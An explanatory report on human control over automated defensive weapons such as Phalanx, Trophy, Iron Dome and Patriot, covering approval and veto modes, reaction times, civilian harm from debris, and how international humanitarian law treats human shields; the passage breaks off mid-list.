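# Human control over automated defensive weapons when civilians may be used as shields

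## What decision is at issue, and for which weapons?

Automated defensive systems are weapons that, once switched on, can detect an incoming threat and fire at it with little or no human input. Armed forces use them to protect ships, vehicles and bases against attacks that leave a crew too little time to respond by hand. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had such systems under human supervision, and noted that some had been in use for decades without much controversy. Their use becomes controversial when civilians are aboard, beside or behind the target, and more so when an enemy has put them there to make the defender hesitate. Since about 2013, much of the debate has been about "meaningful human control", the demand that people, and not only machines, effectively govern a use of force. Governments and scholars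 still disagree about what would satisfy it.

An invented case shows what the decision involves. In wartime, a warship is anchored off a port with an automated gun switched on. A fast boat turns toward it from 900 meters away and holds its course at 40 knots. The boat will reach the ship in about 44 seconds, and the gun has to stop it well before it gets there. The boat sits low in the water, which could mean it has a heavy load of explosives in the bow or just too many people aboard. The gun's radar is tracking it reliably. A camera shows five figures on the open deck, two of whom seem to have their hands behind their backs, and nobody aboard answers the radio.

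The officer in charge does not know whether this is an attack, since the boat may be fleeing something or its throttle may have jammed. The officer also does not know whether the five people are attackers, captives, or passengers unaware of what is in the bow. The effect of firing on them is uncertain too, since shooting the engine might leave them in the water and shooting the bow might set off the charge. Holding fire may do no harm, or it may lead to the loss of the ship and much of its crew. Answering one of these questions would not settle the others, so even with proof that the boat is a bomb, the officer would not know who is on it.

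Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, apply to the shot. They cover defensive fire too, because the law defines an attack as any act of violence against the adversary.

- **Distinction** obliges whoever attacks to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
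- **Precautions** are the feasible steps that the attacker must take to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

For the boat, distinction depends on whether it is attacking and who is aboard. Proportionality means weighing the likely deaths of any captives against the danger to the ship. Precautions are whatever the crew can still do in the remaining seconds, such as zooming in with the camera, firing a warning burst or aiming at the engine.

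The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes this body of law, holds that all three rules presuppose human judgment about the particular situation. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military objectives by nature from those that become military objectives only through their use or intended use. A missile is in the first group whatever anyone is doing with it, while a speedboat is in the second, and the cues that reveal its use are subtle and depend on context. An automated weapon works from a "target profile", a general description such as a shape, a radar signature or a speed. This kind of description suits a missile well. For the boat, the profile can capture the speed of 40 knots and the heading, but an attacker and a panicking fisherman may share both.

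### Approval, veto and fully automatic fire

Who decides whether to fire depends on the gun's mode. In approval mode, the gun tracks and aims at the boat but fires only after an operator agrees. In veto mode, it fires once the boat meets preset conditions, such as a closing speed and a distance, unless an operator stops it. In fully automatic mode, it fires on the same conditions, and no operator is in a position to stop it. If the officer freezes or is busy with a second boat, the gun holds fire in approval mode but shoots in veto mode. This "default on silence", what the system does if no operator answers in time, may matter more to the people on deck than how many officers are watching a screen.

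The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, uses nearly the same categories. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, which corresponds to approval mode. An "operator-supervised autonomous" weapon needs no such selection, but its operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which corresponds to veto mode. The wider term "autonomous weapon system" covers these supervised weapons and those that nobody supervises.

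A single approval can cover a group of targets. The Department of Defense counts a particular flotilla of enemy vessels as a specific target group, so an officer could approve fire on four boats at once, including one with captives on deck that nobody had looked at closely. Approval to fire at any fast boat would be too general to qualify.

Much of the literature describes these modes as having a human "in the loop," who approves, or "on the loop," who can veto. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these phrases to the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defense policy outlet, objects that "loop" language implies continuous human oversight that even conventional weapons lack. The terms "approval" and "veto" describe more directly what the operator has to do.

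A weapon's hardware alone does not determine its mode. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself while an operator supervises, and the company has marketed it that way. Yet according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on each target. Similarly, what happens to the boat would depend on the crew's orders and settings as well as on the ship's gun.

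In veto and fully automatic mode, much of the human decision also happens earlier. Horowitz and Scharre describe people controlling supervised defensive systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding to activate the system, and watching it with the ability to turn it off, rather than by approving each target. The ICRC notes that the person who activates the weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. So the choice that matters most for the five people may have come hours before they appeared, when someone set the gun to fire at small craft inside 500 meters in a harbor where small craft are common. Any account of human control has to cover that choice as well as the shot.

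People disagree about whether to call such a gun an "autonomous weapon", and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, show how widely definitions of the term vary. The definition that the US government and the ICRC broadly share covers missile interceptors that have existed for decades, and even landmines. A 2017 British definition, since superseded, reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the Ministry of Defence to declare that Britain possessed no fully autonomous weapons. "Automated" is less contentious because using it does not commit anyone to a view about how clever the software is.

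### Three ways in which civilians come to harm

Civilians may be on or in the target, as with the boat, a hijacked airliner, or a truck whose driver is held at gunpoint. The harm to them is hard to separate from the success of the defense, because the rounds that stop the boat pass through the deck where the people stand. Using an "anti-materiel" weapon, built to hit objects and not persons, does not help much. Lundgren and Wood point out that such a weapon may still be lethal by design, since some of the objects it destroys have crews.

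US policy illustrates the gap. Since 2023 the Department of Defense has exempted certain supervised systems from its special senior review if they select "materiel targets" to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks (a saturation attack presents more threats at once than operators or weapons can handle in turn). The 2012 version of the policy allowed supervised systems for the same purpose "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Both wordings limit what the weapon may select, but neither by itself addresses people who happen to be on the selected object. A boat is plausibly a materiel target with or without captives aboard, so the category does not protect the captives, although the law of war still applies to the shot.

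In other cases no one is aboard the target, but civilians are near the interception. When an interceptor hits a missile above a city, fragments of both fall on the streets. Lundgren and Wood use this example against a definition that a United Nations expert group agreed in 2026. The group's wording for "lethal" autonomous weapons covers systems capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life, and a system designed purely to destroy objects can meet that description when the wreckage lands on inhabited areas. The moral choice differs from that of the boat because the people under the debris are often the people the missile would have hit, so holding fire does not make them safe. Bystanders are not always threatened by the target, though. A ferry crossing behind the fast boat would be in the gun's line of fire but in no danger from the boat itself.

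Civilians may also be near a launch site at which the defender fires back. Suppose a crew launches rockets from a courtyard beside a school. Interceptors engage the rockets, a radar traces their path back to the courtyard, and the defender attacks it with a shell or an aircraft. This return fire is a separate attack, with its own target and its own civilians at risk. The urgency that justifies automatic interception applies less to it, because it does not stop rockets already in the air. The defender may still have reason to hurry if the crew is about to launch again or drive away, but that is a different argument and needs its own evidence. A good safety record for interceptors over cities would be weak evidence about how a system would handle the boat, and no evidence about strikes on the courtyard.

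### Why a sensor can hardly detect a human shield

A human shield is a civilian or other protected person whose presence someone uses to deter an attack on a military target. Shields may be involuntary (coerced) or voluntary. Schmitt, in *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law*, reports the practice in the American Civil War and the Franco-Prussian War, and cites a British military manual from the start of the First World War that addressed placing prominent civilians on trains in occupied territory.

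*Rule 97. Human Shields*, part of the ICRC's study of customary law, uses the term in a strict sense, which requires that someone intentionally place military objectives and protected persons together with the specific intent of trying to prevent an attack on those objectives. The study's examples include peacekeepers in the former Yugoslavia whose captors held them at ammunition bunkers, a radar site and a communications center that NATO might have bombed. An international tribunal classed this as the use of human shields. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law separates "active" shielding, in which someone moves civilians to a military target, from "passive" shielding, in which someone moves the target to the civilians. If the people on the fast boat are captives whom the attackers brought along for protection, that is active shielding. The rocket crew beside the school may be using passive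 shielding or may have picked the courtyard for its wall and road out, and these two cases look alike from the air.

A tribunal can consider what the captors meant to achieve, but a gun's sensors register things like heat, light, movement, shape and velocity, not purpose. An image of five figures on deck could show captives whom the attackers are displaying, migrants whom the attackers never thought about, volunteers who want to stop the ship from firing, or the attackers themselves. Software could plausibly report at most that people seem to be present, and perhaps that some of them look restrained. Even a person's status, which is a simpler matter than purpose, is hard for a machine to determine. The ICRC describes the signs that someone is surrendering, injured or taking part in the fighting as highly contextual, and adds that this status can change rapidly. To recognize a shield, a system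 would have to determine status and also correctly infer someone else's plan.

The three rules protect people because they are civilians, with or without the label. Lawyers disagree about whether the weighing should differ for coerced and voluntary shields.

### What is in service now

The fastest systems in service are built to hit munitions. The ICRC names close-in weapon systems, which are short-range automatic defenses such as those that protect warships against missiles, and active protection systems, which protect vehicles in a similar way. It reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles and other projectiles, military radars or warships. Most operate only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out, and human operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. The ICRC notes that air-defense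 systems can count as autonomous weapons but generally run on simple, rule-based software rather than AI.

However, Horowitz and Scharre include planes among the threats that supervised defensive systems are meant to stop, and a plane, unlike a shell, may have many people aboard. The ICRC also sees a trend toward looser limits on where armed forces use autonomous weapons and against what. Some of this has already happened with weapons used to attack. Just Security cites the V2U, a Russian munition that loiters over an area, which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous and which can reportedly use AI to find, select and strike targets without an operator.

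A machine that recognizes human shields and decides alone, within milliseconds, whether to fire is nonetheless still largely hypothetical. It would have to detect the people, establish their status, infer why someone had put them there, and weigh their deaths against those of the crew, all as fast as current systems match a radar track to a missile's profile. Nothing in the ICRC's account of current practice comes close to that. The fast boat is closer to what navies could face with their existing weapons, because it takes tens of seconds to arrive and a person may still have some role in controlling the gun.

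## How much time does a defensive weapon have, and where are the civilians?

An automated defensive system goes through roughly the same steps whether the threat is a rocket or a boat. It detects an object, tracks it, classifies it as a threat or not, decides whether to engage it, and fires. Machines have handled detection and tracking for decades. Weapons differ more in how they classify objects and in who decides whether to engage, and these steps matter most to nearby civilians.

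Phalanx, the radar-guided 20 mm gun on US Navy warships, classifies targets automatically using simple criteria. According to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, its control system checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects that are on course to hit the ship and whose speed falls within preset limits, which the crew can adjust. These criteria suit missiles and don't take into account who might be aboard. A boat doing 40 knots, about 20 meters per second, would presumably fall below limits chosen for missiles, so someone would have to change the settings or aim the gun by hand before it could fire at the boat.

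People enter most of an air-defense system's information about civilians beforehand. SIPRI describes operators entering the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft during operations and using them to mark zones where it is safe to fire. Missile-defense systems often also send an electronic query, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. In practice, the query can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly, because one that doesn't reply may be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with broken equipment. Short-range guns like Phalanx rarely have the query system.

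Defenses against drones are often less automated than ship guns. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* (2025), Grigoraș and Mușat of Romania's Land Forces Academy describe current command systems in which operators examine each radar track and activate each weapon by hand. They consider this too slow when decisions must be made within seconds. They would leave identification to people, with help from AI, and automate the steps after it. A person would then still be involved where a mistake about civilians is most likely. But they also expect the automated part to be "completely free of human error", which cannot be right as long as people write its rules and choose its data.

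### How many seconds are left

The time available for all these steps depends on distance and speed:

**time left = (detection range − minimum safe interception range) ÷ closing speed**

The detection range is the distance at which the sensors pick up the threat. The minimum safe interception range is the distance inside which stopping it comes too late, because the blast or the wreck would still reach the defender. Some invented cases show how widely the answer varies:

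- A rocket fired at a tank from 50 meters at 250 meters per second leaves 50 ÷ 250 = 0.2 seconds, even if the defense can stop it right at the armor.
- A missile detected at 6 kilometers, which the ship must stop by 500 meters, closes at 300 meters per second and leaves 5,500 ÷ 300, or about 18 seconds.
- A boat detected at 2,000 meters, which the ship must stop by 400 meters, closes at 20 meters per second and leaves 1,600 ÷ 20 = 80 seconds.

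Published figures fit this arithmetic reasonably well. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021), which uses open sources to describe 28 systems, gives the sequence for Phalanx in automatic mode. The search radar picks up a missile at 10 miles, the fire-control radar locks on at 5, and the gun opens fire at about 2. At 300 meters per second, the missile takes about 43 seconds to get from 10 miles to 2, including 16 seconds after the lock. A missile twice as fast would halve both times.

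Even an automated system may be too slow to stop a rocket. The Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* cites Congressional Budget Office estimates for systems that protect vehicles. A system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could intercept an RPG-7, a common shoulder-fired rocket, only if the shooter stood at least 30 to 100 meters away. A system with a reaction time of half a millisecond could intercept one fired from within 10 meters. A rocket fired from 50 meters away at 250 meters per second would hit the tank in 0.2 seconds, before the slower system had responded. A person needs about that long just to react to a light, so nobody could approve or veto the interception.

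An operator always has less time than the formula gives, because the equipment's reaction and the interceptor's flight take up some of it. SIPRI reports that Rapier, a British air-defense missile, took 6 seconds from detection to launch. A system with that reaction time would leave about 12 of the incoming missile's 18 seconds for everything else, including the interceptor's flight.

Detection range can also mislead, because operators may detect an object long before they have a reason to suspect it. A harbor radar may follow a boat for an hour before the boat does anything odd. The boat in the opening example turned toward the warship at 900 meters, so with the same 400-meter limit the officer would have about 24 seconds to deal with it, not 80.

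An operator has even less time per missile when several arrive together. If six arrive at once and the operator has to examine them one by one, 18 seconds allows only 3 seconds for each. Some attackers deliberately fire projectiles close together. The Congressional Research Service describes the Russian RPG-30, which fires a small decoy a fraction of a second before the main rocket so that the vehicle's defense will engage the decoy.

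### What the systems in service do

SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic or semi-automatic air defenses, far more than the 30 that Horowitz and Scharre counted with supervised systems. It found vehicle protection systems in only about ten countries and sentry guns in fewer. The table below relies mainly on SIPRI and Watts and Bode. Its last row comes from an August 2025 Defense One article, *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*.

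| System | Targets | Who decides to fire | Published reaction time | Civilians most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy, on tanks | Anti-tank missiles and rockets | The system; the crew can switch it off | No figure for Trophy; under 1 millisecond for a Rheinmetall system | People near the vehicle |
| Phalanx, on ships and on land | Missiles, aircraft, helicopters, small fast craft; on land, rockets and shells | The system, with an override, or the crew | No figure; 5–6 seconds for Goalkeeper, a similar Dutch gun | People aboard a boat or aircraft, or in the line of fire |
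| Patriot, on land | Aircraft, drones, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles | Approval or veto mode, depending on the threat | No exact figure | People aboard aircraft or under debris |
| Aegis, on warships | Missiles and aircraft | Fully automatic only in self-defense against anti-ship cruise missiles | No figure | People aboard aircraft |
| Iron Dome, on land | Rockets, artillery and mortar shells | Manual and automatic modes | "Quick", according to its maker | People under the interception |
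| SGR-A1 sentry gun | People entering a guarded zone | An operator | No figure | The person it is aimed at |
| MADIS, on vehicles | Drones | No mode published; the Marine Corps has ordered more autonomy | No figure | People near the drone or in the line of fire |

The case for firing without approval is strongest for vehicle protection systems. SIPRI identified 17 models, all designed to detect, select and engage projectiles on their own because there is too little time for a person to authorize or supervise the shot. People control when the system is on. The crew can override it or shut it down, and when Trophy is on an unmanned vehicle, it reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator. The Congressional Research Service says crews might have to switch such systems off near civilians or soldiers on foot. In a town, that would remove protection where an ambush from 50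 meters is more likely than in open country.

The danger to bystanders comes from the interceptor's blast and fragments, and from the remains of the incoming warhead. The Congressional Budget Office found that most systems then in development used explosive interceptors, and that the United States and Israel tended to choose designs that reduced but did not eliminate the hazard. According to the Marine Corps Gazette's *Trophy Active Protective System* (2018), any system of this kind may endanger infantry near the tank.

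There is little evidence on how large that risk is. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, reported that the US Army's first round of Trophy tests, in 2017, included seven events that measured possible fragment injuries to soldiers on foot. The program manager postponed the planned urban tests. DOT&E reported that by 2019 the Army and Marine Corps had completed 62 live-fire tests, some of them with concrete walls nearby. SIPRI cites a report that Trophy caused no civilian casualties in the 2014 Gaza conflict, but notes that little is known about how these systems affect civilians. People fleeing down a street can't be expected to know to keep away from the tank, as soldiers can learn to do.

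Phalanx has a wider range of targets, and its crew's role depends on the target. In automatic mode it can engage a missile without human input. Against small boats, early versions of the current model reportedly needed a person to point the gun using optical sensors, and the control stations let operators visually identify a target before firing. SIPRI links the use of ship systems against surface craft to the lower risk at sea of hitting bystanders or the wrong target. That is plausible in open water but much less so for a warship anchored off a port. The US Army has also used a land version in cities, to protect places such as Baghdad's Green Zone from rockets and mortar shells.

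Patriot and Aegis can engage both munitions and aircraft with people aboard, so their settings are especially important. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot, found intercepting ballistic missiles "too complex and time-limited for direct, in-the-loop human participation" (quoted in Watts and Bode). An aircraft usually allows more time. For example, if an airliner flying at 250 meters per second first looks suspicious at 50 kilometers, and the crew must act before it comes within 15, they have 140 seconds. But a crew may have set the system up for missiles when an aircraft appears, or may misjudge the aircraft despite having minutes to decide. Crews of both systems have shot down aircraft that were no threat.

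Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets, estimates where each rocket will land and fires interceptors only at those heading toward people or important sites. It therefore has an unusual amount of information about potential harm on the ground, but its operator still has little time. In March 2018 it fired at what turned out to be heavy machine-gun fire from Gaza. The commander of Israel's air defenses, Zvika Haimovich, said the system had been oversensitive and that "we had five seconds to decide". It is unclear how often a person really decides. The US Department of Defense has described Iron Dome as always having a person in the loop, while some analysts call it fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets.

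Sentry guns have much more time. The South Korean Super aEgis II can reportedly detect a person at 3 kilometers by day. If a gun detects someone 2,000 meters away who is running toward it at 5 meters per second, and must stop them by 200 meters, it has six minutes. Yet these guns rely mainly on heat and motion, and SIPRI concludes that they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The SGR-A1, out of service by 2017, only alerted an operator, who could speak to the person and then choose whether to fire. The gun could reportedly recognize raised arms as surrender. The Super aEgis II's maker originally designed it to do everything on its own, but added approval and veto modes after prospective buyers worried about mistakes. The maker says all its users have chosen the approval mode.

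Counter-drone guns are becoming more automated. The Marine Corps' MADIS combines radar and cameras with a jammer, Stinger missiles and a 30 mm gun. Defense One reports that Anduril won a $200 million contract in March 2025 to make MADIS more autonomous. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who commands the US Army's space and missile defense, wants future systems to identify a drone, choose a weapon and defeat the drone without a person, because swarms may soon overwhelm current defenses. He was not describing what MADIS can do now.

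### Where the shortest decisions fall

Decisions in milliseconds are almost entirely limited to vehicle protection, where the target is a munition and the civilians at risk are bystanders. Missiles and rockets at longer range allow seconds, and the civilians are usually below or behind the interception. When people are aboard the target, or are the target, there are usually tens of seconds or minutes, because boats and pedestrians are slow and radar can detect a fast aircraft from far away. The need to act faster than a person can is therefore a good argument for automating Trophy, but not for automating fire on the boat with captives aboard.

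But this pattern depends on how far away the threat first appears, and some threats with people in them appear very close. If the fast boat comes out from behind a moored freighter at 500 meters, a ship with a 400-meter limit has 5 seconds. On land, if a car leaves the line at a checkpoint 60 meters away and accelerates to 15 meters per second, guards who have to stop it by 20 meters have less than 3 seconds. Its passengers may be hostages, or a family whose driver has panicked. These times are still far longer than milliseconds, but they may be too short for anyone to find out who is in the car. More distance, for example from barriers that make vehicles slow down earlier, would protect the passengers better than faster software.

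If a small drone rises over a roof 100 meters away and approaches at 30 meters per second, the defender has 2.5 seconds to stop it before it comes within 25 meters. No one is aboard, so the civilians at risk are again those near the target or beyond it. Many vehicle protection systems can already shoot down drones, or their makers are modifying them to do so, according to TWZ's *Marine Amphibious Combat Vehicles To Get Missile-Swatting Active Protection Systems*. This could blur the classification, because a rocket coming straight at a tank has a distinctive speed and path, but a drone can hover, turn or fly past, and it may belong to a journalist or a rescue team.

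Return fire could break the pattern more seriously. Besides intercepting the rocket, Trophy calculates where the shot came from and reports this to the crew and the unit's battle-management network, according to Leonardo DRS's *TROPHY* (2023), the maker's data sheet. The data sheet does not describe automatic return fire, so the decision to shoot back stays with soldiers. But the same information could aim a gun within moments. If an army connected the two and let the gun fire without a soldier's command, it could fire as quickly as Trophy intercepts a rocket, but at a window or courtyard where civilians may be living.

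### Injuries from falling debris

A successful interception can still hurt people on the ground. In September 2026, debris from an intercepted drone killed a Yemeni and injured two other people in Saudi Arabia's Taif province, according to AP's *Saudi civil defense says falling debris from intercepted Houthi drone kills 1* (2026). The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been firing into Saudi Arabia. The next month, Xinhua's *1 injured, property damaged by ballistic missile debris* (2026) reported an injury in the southern region of Aseer, where missile debris also damaged vehicles and a prayer room. Dunya News' *One injured as intercepted missile debris falls in Riyadh* (2026) reported another injury in Riyadh.

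All three accounts come from the Saudi civil defense agency. They show that debris can injure and kill, but not how often, because interceptions that hurt nobody seldom make the news. They also do not show that automation was to blame, since the same debris would have fallen if a person had approved every shot.

Fragments of an intercepted missile can be dangerous enough to need another interception. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Air Force fires Iron Dome at fragments from Iranian missile* describes Iron Dome firing at the fragments of a missile aimed at Jordan, which a US Aegis system had already hit.

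Interceptor debris can also injure civilians when there is no incoming attack. On 5 September 2026, debris from an Israeli interceptor wounded nine people in Gaza City, according to medical sources cited in EFE's *Nueve gazatíes heridos por un interceptor israelí* (2026). It fell on an area where displaced people were living. The Israeli army said that it had launched the interceptor at a false target, which it later identified as its own fire from operations in southern Gaza, and that it was investigating. Harm from debris is usually defended on the grounds that the incoming missile might have killed more people, but that defense does not apply here.

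The army also attributed an interceptor launch over southern Lebanon later that month to a false identification, according to Israel National News' *IDF* (2026). The outlet had reported a mistaken launch in response to Israeli artillery fire in July, and it reported another at friendly fire in southern Lebanon in August. Mistakes like these arise when a track is classified, before anyone decides whether to shoot. Requiring an operator's approval would prevent them only if the operator had time to use information that the classification lacked, such as a warning that friendly artillery was about to fire.

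## When may a defender fire if civilians are shielding the threat?

A defender may lawfully fire on a military target with civilians aboard if the expected harm to them is not excessive and no feasible alternative would spare them. An enemy who uses human shields breaks the law, but this does not make the target immune or turn the shields into targets. Lawyers disagree mainly about how much a shield's life should count. Some of their answers depend on facts such as whether the people on deck came willingly. The officer watching the fast boat has little chance of learning such facts in 24 seconds.

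### What Additional Protocol I requires

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains most of the rules. Article 49 defines attacks to include defensive violence, so the warship is not exempt just because the boat moved first.

Article 50(1) requires the officer to treat the five people on the boat as civilians if their status is in doubt. That forbids aiming at them, but it doesn't by itself protect the boat, which can be a military objective even with civilians aboard. Article 52(3) may protect the boat. It requires an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object is being used for military purposes to presume that it isn't. A fishing boat arguably qualifies, although the article's examples are places of worship, homes and schools.

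Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only to substantial doubt and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. On that reading, an officer with good but incomplete evidence that the five are attackers may act on it.

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids "excessive" harm but sets no ratio of civilian deaths to military gain. *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (Gill, Geiß and colleagues, 2017), the report of an International Law Association study group, recounts that negotiators settled on "excessive" after some states would not accept "proportionate", the word used in an early draft. The study group would judge the attacker by what a reasonably well-informed person in the same position would have expected from the information available.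 A court would therefore ask what the officer knew or should have known, not what divers later found in the wreck. What the officer should have known could matter a good deal with an automated gun, because ignorance might not be an excuse if the ship's camera showed bound hands for ten seconds and nobody was looking at the screen.

Article 51(7) forbids using the presence or movements of civilians to protect military objectives or operations from attack. Under Article 51(8), a breach by one side does not release the other from its duties toward civilians, including the duty to take precautions. If the boat's crew tied captives to the rail, the crew broke Article 51(7), but the officer still owes the captives everything Article 57 requires.

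Under Article 57, the officer must do everything feasible to verify that the boat is a military objective, and must choose the weapon and the way of using it so as to minimize harm to the people aboard. The officer must also give an effective warning "unless circumstances do not permit". If it becomes apparent that the boat isn't attacking, or that the harm would be excessive, the officer must cancel or suspend the attack. This duty continues while the gun is firing. It is easier to comply with a gun that fires in short bursts, giving the officer a chance to look between them, than with one that keeps firing until its radar loses the target.

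Article 49(3) limits this part of the treaty to warfare that may affect civilians on land and to attacks on land targets from the sea or air. It may therefore not cover a ship firing at a boat in open water, unless the rounds or the explosion could reach the port. Article 57(4) still requires "all reasonable precautions" at sea and in the air. Beyond that, the captives depend on customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding even without a treaty. Gill and colleagues report that it is widely accepted that the customary rules on attacks apply on land, at sea and in the air.

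### States outside the treaty

According to Cliffipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Several of the largest users of automated defenses are therefore not parties, but customary international law still requires them to act proportionately. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2026), on the war between Israel, the United States and Iran, states the proportionality rule in nearly the same words as the treaty, although none of the three countries is a party to it.

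The ban on using human shields is also part of customary law, which applies it in civil wars as well as wars between states. *Rule 97. Human Shields* traces the ban partly to war crimes trials after the Second World War, including the Student case of 1946 and the High Command trial of 1948. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which nearly every state has ratified, prohibits using shields too, but mainly for people in the hands of a state that is not their own. *Addressing the Use of Human Shields*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, adds that using shields is a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court.

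Customary law has been less clear about whether to presume civilian status in cases of doubt. From 2015 the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, its main legal guide for the armed forces, denied that customary law contained any such presumption. Leading experts called this a "clear error", according to Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The department reversed its position in July 2023. Its general counsel, Caroline Krass, explained in Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that people and objects are now legally presumed civilian unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The revision also describes a duty to take feasible steps to verify targets.

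Krass added that commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of what they know. That fairly describes the officer's predicament but leaves open how good the information has to be. Voss (2023) argues in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* that the revision significantly changes the department's reading of the law but creates confusion about how to apply it.

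### Is intercepting a munition an "attack"?

All these duties apply to attacks, and it is not obvious that destroying an unmanned rocket in flight is one. It arguably is, because the rocket is enemy military equipment, the interceptor destroys it by force, and Article 49's definition of attacks includes defensive violence. But one could also argue that the interceptor does no violence to the adversary and only limits the effects of an attack the adversary has already made.

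Case law offers little help. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) notes that in the Ntaganda case, the appeals judges of the International Criminal Court wrote separately on the meaning of "attack" and gave no unified definition. The article also examines a related case, in which a defender takes control of an incoming missile and redirects it. It argues that sending the missile back toward the adversary is an attack, because the defender chooses a new place for it to strike. Sending it toward people under the defender's own control raises a different problem, which involves human rights law as well as the law of war.

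An ordinary interception resembles the second case more than the first, because the debris often falls on the defender's own population. Those people would still have legal protection if the interception were not classed as an attack. Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and Article 58 obliges a state to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks.

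Whether an interception counts as an attack hardly affects the decision when the rocket is heading for the same people the debris would endanger. It matters more when the rocket is heading for an airfield on the edge of a town and would be intercepted above the town. If the interception is an attack, the defender must weigh the expected harm from debris against the value of the aircraft on the ground, and might have to let the rocket through. There is little doubt that firing on a crewed enemy boat is an attack, because it is plainly violence against the adversary. If the crew turn out to be fishermen, the officer can't escape the duty to verify by arguing that they were never the adversary, because the duty exists to prevent that mistake.

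### How much does a shield's life count?

There is broad agreement that coerced shields count as civilians in the proportionality assessment. Gill and colleagues' study group, which disagreed on much else, was unanimous about this. It also rejected the idea that civilians who stay after a warning become voluntary shields, since they may be unable to leave or have other reasons for staying. If the boat's captives are captured sailors rather than civilians, the text of the proportionality rule doesn't mention them, but the group agreed that killing them may also make an attack unlawful.

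How much weight coerced shields should get is more controversial. Article 51(8) preserves the attacker's duties but doesn't specify that weight. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, argues in *The Conduct of Hostilities under the Law of International Armed Conflict* that proportionality still applies but that the test of excessiveness should be relaxed, because an enemy who surrounds a target with civilians makes higher casualties unavoidable. The British military manual seems to support this, since it allows the enemy's unlawful activity to be taken into account when considering whether the harm was proportionate.

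Adil Haque, a legal scholar, challenges that reading in Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense's Law of War Manual*. The manual's general editor, A. P. V. Rogers, had used similar language elsewhere about what a tribunal should weigh when reviewing an attack. Haque thinks that the manual's passage may likewise be advice to judges rather than permission for commanders. A tribunal might reasonably acquit an officer in a borderline case without implying that officers may plan borderline attacks. Haque also argues that the rule compares civilian harm with military advantage, and that the enemy's crime of tying captives to the boat changes neither.

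*Chink in the Armor*, on the other hand, contends that combatants must never let shields block access to a target, because the tactic will continue as long as it works. Giving full weight to shields' lives does give a ruthless enemy some protection. But an enemy may also want the shields to die because their deaths would cause outrage, in which case firing would reward the tactic too. Haque replies that deterring future shielding is a speculative advantage, while the proportionality rule counts only "concrete and direct" ones. Gill and colleagues' group likewise excluded advantages based on hope or speculation. The incentive argument is therefore better as a case for changing the law than as an interpretation of it.

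#### Voluntary shields

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and harm to them during that time does not count as civilian harm. If voluntary shielding is direct participation, the defender's assessment of civilian harm excludes volunteer shields, who would otherwise count fully.

Schmitt considers people who deliberately shield a military objective to be taking a direct part in hostilities, because they are trying to affect the fighting and may protect a target more effectively than a concrete wall would. Bouchié de Belle, in *Chained to cannons or wearing targets on their T-shirts*, argues that even voluntary shields remain civilians who are not taking a direct part. Gill and colleagues' group split on the question.

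The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) takes a middle position. As Haque summarizes it, volunteers participate directly only if they create a physical obstacle, such as by blocking a bridge so that soldiers can't cross. People who stand on a roof to discourage an air strike create only a legal obstacle, because the bomb would destroy the building anyway. On this reading, volunteers on the fast boat would usually keep their protection, because their bodies would not stop the gun's rounds from disabling the boat. They could lose it by doing something else, such as steering. Haque's own test is narrower and requires the obstruction to be an integral part of an operation likely to directly cause serious harm.

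The US position has changed more than once:

- In 2015 the *Law of War Manual* listed human shields among the people whose expected deaths would not prohibit an attack under the proportionality rule. It did not separate volunteers from captives.
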